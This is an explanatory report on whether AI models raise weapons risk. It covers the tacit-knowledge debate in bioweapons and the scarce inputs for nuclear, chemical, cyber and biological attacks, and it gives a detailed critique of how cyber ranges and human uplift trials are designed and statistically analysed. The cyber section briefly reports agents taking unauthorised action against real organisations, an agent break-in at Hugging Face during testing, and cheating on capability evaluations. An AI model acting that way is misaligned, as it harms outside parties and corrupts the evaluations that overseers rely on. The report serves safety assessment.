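*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the American research institute RAND, argues that the tacit knowledge barrier has given people a false sense of security. It says safety assessors should stop presuming that nobody can make a biological weapon without tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, explains the reasoning. What people call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate abilities. Once someone has identified an ability, they can often put it into words, which by definition means it is no longer tacit, and a language model may be able to give guidance on it.

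This argument works well for weak tacit knowledge but less well for somatic knowledge, since a person who can describe a skill perfectly may still be unable to perform it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also has an answer to it. She accepts that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit, but objects to analysts who define the whole category as laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. If a team's knowledge exceeds the sum of what its members know, a list of separate abilities will leave some of it out, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much.

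Part of this dispute is about words. Suppose a model learns to explain something that only experienced scientists used to know. Brent and McKelvey would say that the barrier was never as solid as people thought, while a defender of the barrier could say that the knowledge was not really tacit. Both would agree that users can now get help they couldn't get before, and an assessor should care more about that than about whether the knowledge is called tacit.

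Brent and McKelvey also discuss a Norwegian terrorist who had no formal scientific training but taught himself, largely from online sources, to build a bomb. His case shows that such a person can carry out a demanding technical project alone. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and it involved explosives. According to the University of Virginia post, he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems and adapt to practical constraints. That sounds like someone acquiring know-how through practice, which suggests that an apprenticeship is not the only way to get it, but not that he could have succeeded without know-how. Brent and McKelvey's evidence about AI comes from conversations with three models from 2024, so it doesn't measure uplift.

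Jia and colleagues also object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier, but for a different reason. The terms weak, somatic and communal explain why knowledge is hard to pass on, but not how long it takes to acquire. Hardly anyone can explain how to balance on a bicycle, yet children learn to do it quickly. Jia and colleagues therefore rank skills by how hard they are to acquire, from routine execution, where a person follows documented instructions and improves by repetition, to expert judgment. An assessor should ask which skills a dangerous outcome actually requires, since a skill can be very hard to learn yet unnecessary.

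Jia and colleagues' objection is fair to people who use "tacit knowledge" to mean any kind of laboratory skill. It is less fair to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose book they cite, because most of her evidence concerns trained scientists who already had the routine skills and still struggled for years. The scale also describes what one person can learn, so it has no obvious place for knowledge that a team holds together or for the work of joining the stages. She could accept every estimate on it and still think that most groups would fail. Jia and colleagues could reply, without disputing her history, that some forms of misuse would not need what the Soviet teams were trying to learn. A more careful definition of tacit knowledge would not settle that disagreement.

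### How much can the failures prove?

The 2014 book compares five programmes. Egert summarises the results. Bleek and Jacques Hymans, a nuclear proliferation scholar who also reviewed the book, raise most of the problems in the last column of the table.

| Programme | Result, according to the book | Problem for an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Full research, production and testing capability after almost three decades, but no weapon that suited the military | The military's needs set the standard |
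| Soviet Union | Large stocks of agents, but short of its goals | It achieved a lot despite its bad organisation |
| Iraq | Failure | The regime replaced good scientists with party loyalists |
| South Africa | Failure | It did supply the assassination weapons it was mainly meant to develop |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Failure | Bungling may explain much of it |

Three outright failures are too few to establish that success is very unlikely. If each of those programmes had started with a one in five chance of success, all three would have failed about half the time. We also don't know whether the programmes on record are typical. A secret project that its members abandoned may have left no trace, and including such projects would add to the recorded failures. A competent group might also have stayed hidden, although a successful attack would be difficult to hide.

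Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air, or to use anthrax at all. These were Aum's attempt and the anthrax letters, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the letters, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the letters support the view that experience matters, but they also count against the idea that only a large team can kill anyone.

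The rarity of biological attacks is weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because terrorists may not want to try. Egert points out that a terrorist group can usually do something simpler and more certain, so it has little reason to spend years on a project that may not work. If he is right, the rarity reflects attackers' preferences as well as their abilities, and we can't easily separate the two.

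Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy itself pushes groups towards bad management, because people who fear detection recruit for loyalty and restrict what their members can tell each other. In her 2012 article she found the same constraints in small programmes as in large ones. This makes bad management hard for a future attacker to avoid, whereas a sensible leader might succeed if the earlier failures had happened because the leaders were foolish.

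But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Hymans asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything when its organisation was the opposite of what good science needs. The book credits the country's strong scientific tradition, but Iraq also began with reasonably good scientists and did much worse. Hymans suggests that the Soviet programme may have been so large and fragmented that its scientists could escape some of Moscow's interference, while Iraq's scientists could not escape their government's. If so, secret programmes vary a good deal in how badly they treat their experts, and an assessor should not assume that the next one will be as bad as Iraq's.

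Enforcement also helps keep capabilities out of reach. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the mere threat of an inspection or a police visit has led programmes to stop work, move equipment or destroy material. She therefore recommends stronger export controls and on-site inspections. A capability that is out of reach partly because people fear discovery could come within reach if inspections stopped, even if nobody learned anything new.

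The Soviet Union's struggles, despite all its resources, are strong evidence that a small group could not reproduce the Soviet programme, but much weaker evidence about projects that the Soviet military would have considered useless. Large programmes create some of their own difficulties, such as handing work between distant sites, which a few people in one room would avoid. However, those people would also have far fewer skills between them and nobody to call in when they got stuck.

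Hymans presses this point hardest, complaining that the book never defines success, so readers can't tell whether its barriers would stop every weapon or only weapons good enough for an army. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and he writes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, so a weapon can evidently be very dangerous long before its makers consider it finished.

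A less ambitious aim should need less skill, but nobody has established how much less. The Sverdlovsk accident arose from an enormous state programme, so it doesn't show what beginners could produce. Aum had no military specifications to meet and still failed. Hymans himself calls the idea of a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in his basement a "complete Hollywood fantasy", and he considers the book a strong answer to the more alarming predictions.

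He wrote that in 2016, long after all five programmes had ended. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, wondered whether the book's claims would still hold with new tools such as gene editing, and asked exactly when tacit knowledge matters and how often the tools fail. The same questions apply to AI. Forty years of mistaken predictions about de-skilling are a reason to be sceptical of the next one, but each prediction concerned a different technology, and none of the historical programmes had an assistant that could answer questions.

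The history supports a claim such as "an untrained person with only written instructions is very unlikely to reproduce a state's weapon within a few years". It gives much less support to the same claim about a small, patient group that includes experienced scientists and wants a cruder weapon. Assessors would need evidence about complete projects to say anything firm about that group. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants them to watch how scientists use AI in real experiments and ask whether help at one stage affects later ones. Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover everything a technical project needs to succeed. They disagree mainly about what to do in the meantime. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would wait for such evidence before regulating, but Brent and McKelvey think waiting is dangerous.

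## Why does the answer differ between nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats?

The same advice can matter a great deal for one kind of attack and hardly at all for another, because attackers need several things and some are much harder to get than others. An assessor should therefore ask what most would-be attackers lack and whether the advice supplies it.

Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material for a weapon and, once it has the material, a 1 in 2 chance of making the weapon work. Its overall chance is 1 in 2,000. Perfect instructions could at most double that chance, by making the second step certain. Leaving the material unguarded could make the overall chance hundreds of times higher. If material were easy to get and skill were rare, help with skill could make the larger difference.

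Information can still be dangerous when material is scarce. If a weapon would kill 100,000 people, information that raises the chance of success from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds 50 expected deaths for each group that tries. But losing the hardest barrier would add far more, so that barrier is usually the one to protect first.

### Nuclear weapons

Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb, wrote in his memoirs that setting off a nuclear explosion was a "trivial job" for someone who had the right material. *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?*, a 1987 assessment by Carson Mark and four colleagues from the Los Alamos weapons programme, was more cautious. They thought that no "fly-by-night terrorist group" could produce a sophisticated device, though they could imagine a programme with a nation's resources, facilities and time producing one.

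People can easily overstate that judgment. The University of Vermont's *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, apparently an evidence sheet for debaters, includes the passage but omits "sophisticated" from its title. Ted Taylor, one of the five experts, plainly didn't think every nuclear device was beyond terrorists. His warnings about crude terrorist bombs had inspired Phillips's term paper at Princeton.

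Alvarez therefore meant any nuclear explosion at all, while the Los Alamos group meant a weapon that a military designer would respect. Even so, Alvarez's "trivial" is hard to accept. Wigner, an equally eminent physicist, had expected the design work at Los Alamos to be easy and was badly wrong, although Alvarez, unlike Wigner, had seen the engineering.

Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, reach a conclusion between the two. They think a nuclear attack might be among the most difficult missions a terrorist group could attempt. But if a highly capable group obtained enough material, they see little reason to be confident that it would fail.

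Matthew Bunn told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that making the nuclear material for a bomb was well beyond any plausible terrorist group. Making it took more than 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project. Terrorists would have to steal the material or get it from someone who already had it.

Alvarez's view and the Los Alamos view both lead to the same policy of guarding nuclear material. If Alvarez was right, the material is the only serious obstacle. If the Los Alamos group was right, skill is an obstacle too, but a hostile government could supply it, and nobody can keep count of how many skilled people have joined a secret project. A government can count its nuclear material and notice when some is missing, but it can't recover a leaked document that the thief may have copied.

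An evaluator who tests only how well a model explains nuclear physics is therefore testing help with something that is less scarce for terrorists than fissile material. A state, however, may be able to build the plants that make the material. The Nth Country Experiment assumed that its imaginary country had done so, which left design as the main problem. Help with design could save such a state time, even if it would be useless to a group with no material.

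### Explosives and chemical weapons

Explosives precursors, the chemicals used to make homemade explosives, also have ordinary uses, so governments can't remove them all from sale. The European Union instead controls who may buy them. Under its Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, members of the public may buy restricted precursors only if their country issues licences and grants them one. According to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), the authorities must consider whether an applicant has a real need, whether something safer would work, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Sellers must ask business customers who they are and how they intend to use the product. Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

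In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security asked the National Academies, a scientific advisory body, to study the same problem, which led to the report *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). The committee considered retail sales a substantial vulnerability that federal rules had largely neglected. It compared a ban on sales to the public, a licensing system, a register of purchases, and more training and reporting under the existing rules. According to the National Academies' *New Report Calls for Greater Oversight of Precursor Chemicals* (2017), the committee did not identify a best option, partly because it lacked the time and the mandate for a full analysis of costs and benefits.

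Regulators in America and Europe have thus treated materials as the barrier worth strengthening. This is good evidence of what they think they can control, but it doesn't show that the materials were scarce to begin with. The American committee was worried because the materials were common. The laws are meant to make them scarce, because a shop can refuse a sale but nobody can withdraw instructions that have already spread.

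Controlling chemicals works less well than guarding nuclear material. When governments have controlled a single chemical, terrorists have historically switched to another, so the National Academies advised policymakers to consider controls that cover several chemicals at once and to revisit their priorities regularly. Each extra restriction also affects customers with harmless purposes. Because switching takes knowledge, information still matters even when materials are controlled.

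Laws about explosives are a poor guide to chemical weapons, which may fail for other reasons. Aum Shinrikyo had money and a nerve agent, but difficulty delivering the agent limited the deaths. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "scarce human expertise" as the main current barrier. If that is right, a model that could do the work of a leading specialist would matter more than one that helped its user find supplies.

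### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens largely on computers, so an AI system may be able to carry it out instead of advising someone who does. For the same reason, evaluators can safely let a model attempt a whole attack on a cyber range, a network built for testing with weaknesses planted in it. The software can behave much as it would in a real office, but no customer loses data, and the evaluators can reset the network and repeat the test.

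A cyber range is safe only if the model can't get out of it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine exercise of 122 runs. In another cyber test, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

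AISI's best-known range is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The latest scores come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

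| Reported | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The two most reliable released closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are not many. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. However, the newer version also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence of improvement because the older one had never finished it.

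In a long attack, small differences in reliability at each step also make a large difference to how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six in ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and models tend to stall at particular ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never completed an attack.

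The range is easier to attack than a real company's network because the model starts with access to the network, a route to the end definitely exists, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. The results may also understate what the models can do, because AISI capped the computing power for each attempt and the models were still improving when they reached the cap. AISI has also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a good reason to check what a model did as well as its score.

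Tests on real products remove some of these doubts. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to give GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On a separate set of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical cyber level and is initially giving only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

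Some sceptics doubt that such scores mean much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. The lack of a catastrophe counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that the models lack the abilities the tests found, because safeguards, competent defenders and a shortage of motivated attackers would also explain it. The Hugging Face break-in has since made it harder to argue that these abilities exist only in simulations.

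The expert skill needed for this kind of cyberattack used to be scarce, but it is becoming less scarce for attacks on weakly defended targets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run on its cyber ranges at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A user could afford many failed attempts at that price. A model that finishes three attempts in ten has about a 97% chance of finishing at least one of ten, provided that the failures don't alert anybody. Failures might alert someone on a defended network, so good defences could limit the value of cheap retries.

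Access to a capable model then becomes one of the remaining barriers. A developer can monitor or cut off the users of a closed model, but loses that control once it publishes the weights. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished the 32-step range just over three months after Mythos Preview first did, though less reliably.

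### Why biology is harder to judge

Biological threats combine features of the other cases. An AI system may be able to do some of the work outright on a computer, but the rest needs people, equipment and time in a laboratory. Controls on materials help, but because organisms reproduce, an inventory gives less protection than it does for nuclear material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls rare expert talent "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". This does not settle what is scarce for someone who wants to make a known weapon, and Jia and colleagues and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree largely about that question.

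The scarce input can also change. If AI systems made expert advice common, more projects would fail for lack of materials or manual skill, and controls on materials would become more valuable. An assessor who correctly identified expertise as the barrier could be wrong a few years later.

AISI runs the whole task in cyber, but nobody can settle these questions that way. Releasing a dangerous agent to see whether it worked would be an attack, and stopping just before release would still leave a real weapon in the laboratory. Evaluators have to test parts of the work, such as written planning, computer tasks and harmless laboratory exercises, and estimate how the parts would fit together.

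The cyber results show how far off such an estimate could be. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which test separate skills, but the same version finished the 32-step range in only 30% of its attempts. Nobody could have worked out the second figure from the first alone. AISI could measure it by building the range, but a biosecurity evaluator who sees a model or a novice do well on the parts has no equivalent test of the whole.

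## How is uplift measured?

Evaluators' safe tests for biology range from exam questions for a model to weeks of laboratory work for beginners. The tests that most resemble the real task usually give the best evidence about it, but they cost the most and take the longest. Evaluators therefore run few of them, and newer models have often been released by the time the results are ready.

No test of this kind measures biological risk directly, as NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) points out. The document describes a project in which evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States are trying to make their results easier to compare. To draw conclusions about risk from a result, an assessor also needs a threat model, which describes the attacker, their circumstances and how the AI's help would lead to harm.

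### Testing the model alone

The Frontier Model Forum defines a benchmark as a fixed set of questions or tasks for a model. A computer can usually mark the results, so evaluators can repeat the test cheaply and compare models. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, but not that a person could use the answers, because no people took part in the test.

A low score is harder to interpret. NTI accepts one as evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators got the model to perform at its best, which is called elicitation. Even setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators don't always report the setting.

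High scores can mislead too. The model may have seen the questions during training, or it may be guessing, which would earn about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. OpenAI once rewrote a published multiple-choice benchmark as open questions to make it harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but nobody could then compare the results with scores on the original. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and proposes a standard for reporting such tests. Developers would state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and when they chose those scores.

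A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same questions, so some evaluators also give the questions to experts. The comparison depends on who the experts are, how long they have, which tools they can use and whether they are paid to try hard. Some developers have claimed that a model scores "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

Even if a model beats experts in a fair comparison, a beginner may not be able to get the same knowledge out of it, because experts write the test questions in technical language that a beginner may not know. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that this is one reason benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how much a model helps beginners.

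Experts can also red-team the model, which means questioning it to try to draw out harmful help. They can follow up an interesting answer and find dangers that nobody thought to write a question about. But Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming usually ends as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone has asked whether a user could act on it. Experts may also fill the gaps in an answer without noticing, and so overrate its value to someone who couldn't fill them.

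### Testing people with the model

Measuring uplift properly requires human participants as well as a model. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, those who chose AI might be more able or motivated, and the researchers could mistake their better results for an effect of the AI.

In a written planning trial, participants write a plan for a harmful project and experts grade it. A plan can cover the whole project without anyone handling anything dangerous. However, nobody carries it out, so the trial can't show that the plan would work or that its author could follow it. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed strongly doubted that tasks on paper or a computer are good stand-ins for a real attack.

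*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews four early exercises in planning and gathering information. In the first, Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to small groups of students but had no group that used only the internet, so they could not measure uplift. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic later made the comparison with internet-only groups. The paper calls for more precise threat models, clearer controls, more realistic tests, and research on how AI affects every stage between a harmful intention and actual harm.

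In computer-based trials, participants do a task instead of describing how they would do it. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, for example, novices answered difficult biology questions with or without LLMs. The answers are usually right or wrong, so grading depends less on the grader's judgment. But when a task is done entirely on a computer, the model may be doing all of it, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third group in which the AI works alone.

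Suppose people succeed 10% of the time alone, the AI succeeds 60% of the time alone, and people with the AI succeed 50% of the time. The AI makes people five times as likely to succeed, but they would do even better by copying its answers. A better interface, or a little more trust in the model, could therefore raise the uplift without any improvement in the model.

Wet-lab trials come closest to the real task because participants have to turn advice into a physical result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. In a larger 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people spent eight weeks on five harmless tasks that resembled stages of work with viruses. Because these participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join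 the tasks into one project, Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a novice could carry out a complete project.

Trials with people can take months, while developers release new models much more often. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. The idea is sensible, but it needs many comparable trials. So far there are only a few trials, and most used different tasks.

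The Frontier Model Forum recommends expert red-teaming to judge whether a model can produce or assess dangerous ideas, and uplift studies to judge whether it can help non-experts when their work goes wrong. The Forum doesn't expect any single test to be enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Choosing the people and the tools

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to decide which of a terrorist's characteristics matter and find harmless people who share them. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work, but half of their participants came from biological fields, and 81% were undergraduates. The Los Alamos volunteers had never worked in a biology laboratory, but a national laboratory had hired them, so they were not a random sample of beginners. Volunteers who work together may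 also help each other, which makes it harder to measure what each person can do alone.

Experts are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. Unless the groups are large, one group may have better scientists by chance. One solution is to compare each expert's performance on one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half of the experts using AI first.

Volunteers on an hourly wage may also lose interest in a task that a determined attacker might pursue for months. McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying bonuses for progress to keep volunteers motivated, but point out that bonuses also give people in the control arm a reason to cheat by using AI at home.

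If some people in the control arm use AI, the trial will underestimate uplift. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 6% to 12%, and one in five of them secretly uses it. The control arm's success rate will be about 7.2%, and the measured ratio will fall from 2 to about 1.7. Participants can also cause this error unintentionally by reading an AI-written answer at the top of a page of search results.

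Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the participants' devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI occasionally anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. They also blocked email and messaging in both groups, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. These restrictions made it easier to isolate the effect of AI, but a real beginner could ask other people for help, and might then gain less from a chatbot or need it less.

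The researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures the help an ordinary user would get, while a trial with them off comes closer to measuring what the model can do, which matters if the safeguards might fail or someone might steal the model. Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. NTI stresses that a test of safeguards is not evidence that the underlying model lacks the capability. A developer who reports only results with safeguards on may therefore make a model seem less capable than it is.

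### Why a trial may find too little

A participant who uses a model badly gets less out of it than an attacker who has practised. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in how to use chatbots, yet 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, though they could have photographed their work and asked what was wrong with it. But on the one task where the researchers checked, people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed. Using AI more evidently isn't enough to improve results, though using it more skilfully might be.

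Training can also distort the result. If only the AI group receives it, its members may learn some biology from the trainers, and the measured uplift from the AI will include the effect of that teaching. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training everyone before assigning the groups.

The interface through which people use a model also matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, because they expected beginners to prefer it to text. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to a text-based model, which seemed to solve the problem, although some participants complained that its answers were too long. If they had kept the original version, their results might have reflected the faults of an interface that a sensible attacker would have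 abandoned.

Short trials leave people little time to learn. Hong and colleagues' participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could not study the tasks between them. The total of 156 hours is less than a tenth of a working year. By contrast, one of Anthropic's thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, assumed an attacker with up to a year to invest. More time would probably raise the success rate both with and without AI, but its effect on the gap could go either way. The gap may narrow if AI mainly helps people learn faster, because the control group could eventually catch up, but it may keep growing if AI helps people solve problems they would never have solved alone.

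Models also improve while researchers are studying them. Hong and colleagues added new models as they came out, so participants got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, near the end of the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the version instead, so that everyone knows which model produced the result, though this leaves the result further out of date. With either approach, finding little uplift from older models doesn't show that current ones would also provide little.

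### Why a trial may find too much

An easy proxy task can make novices seem more capable than they are, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate uplift. If 80% of the control arm succeeds, even a 100% success rate with AI is only 1.25 times as high. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore want a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Their own task was too easy by this standard, but it may have been harder than it looked because staff helped participants who got stuck.

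A very hard task has the opposite problem, because almost nobody may complete it with or without AI. Such a task is good at detecting a dramatic benefit from AI but poor at detecting a moderate one. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments and having everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the one before. Researchers can then see where people get stuck and whether AI helps there. But completing more segments is weaker evidence of danger than completing the whole task, because someone who stops halfway has made nothing.

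Supplying materials also raises success rates. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had a fully equipped laboratory and chose what they needed from a stock list that included some items of no use to them. Supplying these things can make AI seem more useful to a real project than it is, if AI would have been little help in obtaining them. If AI would have helped a lot, the trial leaves out part of its benefit.

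Graders can inflate measured uplift by giving higher marks to text that is longer or better written. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this among the main threats to such trials, and it is most serious for written plans. Hiding which group wrote a plan helps only a little if graders can recognise a chatbot's style. Physical results are easier to judge fairly. Hong and colleagues had two staff members collect samples from both groups and mix them together, so that nobody who assessed the work knew who had used AI.

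The researchers also had to change some of their pass marks. They lowered one after the trial had finished because the laboratory could not supply enough material for participants to reach it. They made this change before they knew which group anyone was in, so they could not pick the mark that gave the more interesting answer. They had also registered the trial publicly before it began, so readers could see changes of this kind.

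The hardest problem with proxies is knowing whether success at one predicts success at the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first testing whether a proxy predicts success at other harmless tasks. Their example of a minimum standard is that proxy scores should predict more than 25% of the variation in scores on similar tasks. This is better than intuition, but a proxy could meet the standard and still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. Nobody can check whether a proxy that predicts success at harmless tasks also predicts it at the dangerous one.

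### Could the trial have detected an effect?

Suppose 75 people work with AI and 75 without it, and 12% of the first group succeed, compared with 6% of the second. (A real trial would differ slightly, since 6% of 75 is four and a half people.) The risk ratio is 12 ÷ 6 = 2.

Luck affects who succeeds, so the true ratio may be higher or lower. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. If they ran the trial many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. They usually do the calculation with logarithms, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. With 9 successes in one group and 4.5 in the other, the standard error of the logarithm, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

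√(1/9 − 1/75 + 1/4.5 − 1/75) ≈ 0.55.

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −0.39 to 1.78, or about 0.68 to 5.9 when converted back to ratios. The result is therefore compatible with an AI that makes people a third less likely to succeed and with one that makes them almost six times as likely.

The interval includes 1, which would mean no uplift, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though people with AI did twice as well. That phrase means only that chance could easily have produced the difference. To show that AI had no important effect, they would need a much narrower interval around 1.

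A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real effect exists. If AI doubles the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size has a power of only about 25%. The groups would have to differ by about 9 percentage points for a significant result, and the true difference is only 6. About three in four such trials would miss the doubling, and the rest would tend to exaggerate it. For example, if 6% of the control group succeeded, about 16% of the AI group would have to succeed for a significant result, which is a ratio of about 2.7.

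The table shows the approximate power of a trial with 75 people in each group.

| True success rate without AI | True success rate with AI | Risk ratio | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 2 | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 77% |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | Over 99% |
| 6% | 18% | 3 | 62% |
| 6% | 30% | 5 | 98% |

A trial can therefore have plenty of people and still have too few successes to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them 90% power. Far fewer people succeeded than they expected. Afterwards, they estimated that their chance of detecting a doubling of the odds had been only about 36%. When success is rare, doubling the odds is close to doubling the success rate. Their main test looked only for an improvement, which made one easier to detect.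 The same kind of test would also raise the 25% in the example to about 36%.

Researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, and nearly 600 to have a 95% chance. Vaccaro and colleagues call for a 95% chance, but only of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase, which here would be a rise from 6% to 30% and would require only 75 people in each group. That threshold seems too high for catastrophic weapons, where even a doubling is worth detecting.

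Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence should be. Vaccaro and colleagues, who worry most about missed dangers, accept the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would cut the power in the example from 25% to about 6%. That standard is reasonable for announcing a discovery but poor for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because almost any small trial would seem reassuring.

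Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies shouldn't rely on significance tests. They think people vary too much and trials will usually be too small, so researchers should record in detail what participants do and where AI helps them. Researchers can use these observations to explain how uplift happens and to improve the next trial, but not to show that uplift is small, which developers often want to claim.

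For that claim, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then check whether their results rule out an effect that large. With a threefold increase as the limit, the trial in the example would have failed the test, because its results are compatible with ratios well above three.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. They had no equivalence tests to rely on, and based this partly on trials that had found no significant difference and partly on the many other things an attacker needs. They acknowledged that the trials were small and said that later models might be different. But trials that small could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the evidence supported only the weaker conclusion that nobody had yet demonstrated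 such an effect.

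## What have written and computer-based tests found?

Peppin and colleagues based their early reassurance partly on two trials from January 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI. Both trials used chatbots from 2023, so they are poor evidence about current models. They are still worth examining because people drew firmer conclusions from them than the data supported, and could easily do the same with newer trials.

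Trials like these can show that people with AI give better answers or write better plans, but that may not make them more capable of causing harm.

### RAND's planning exercise

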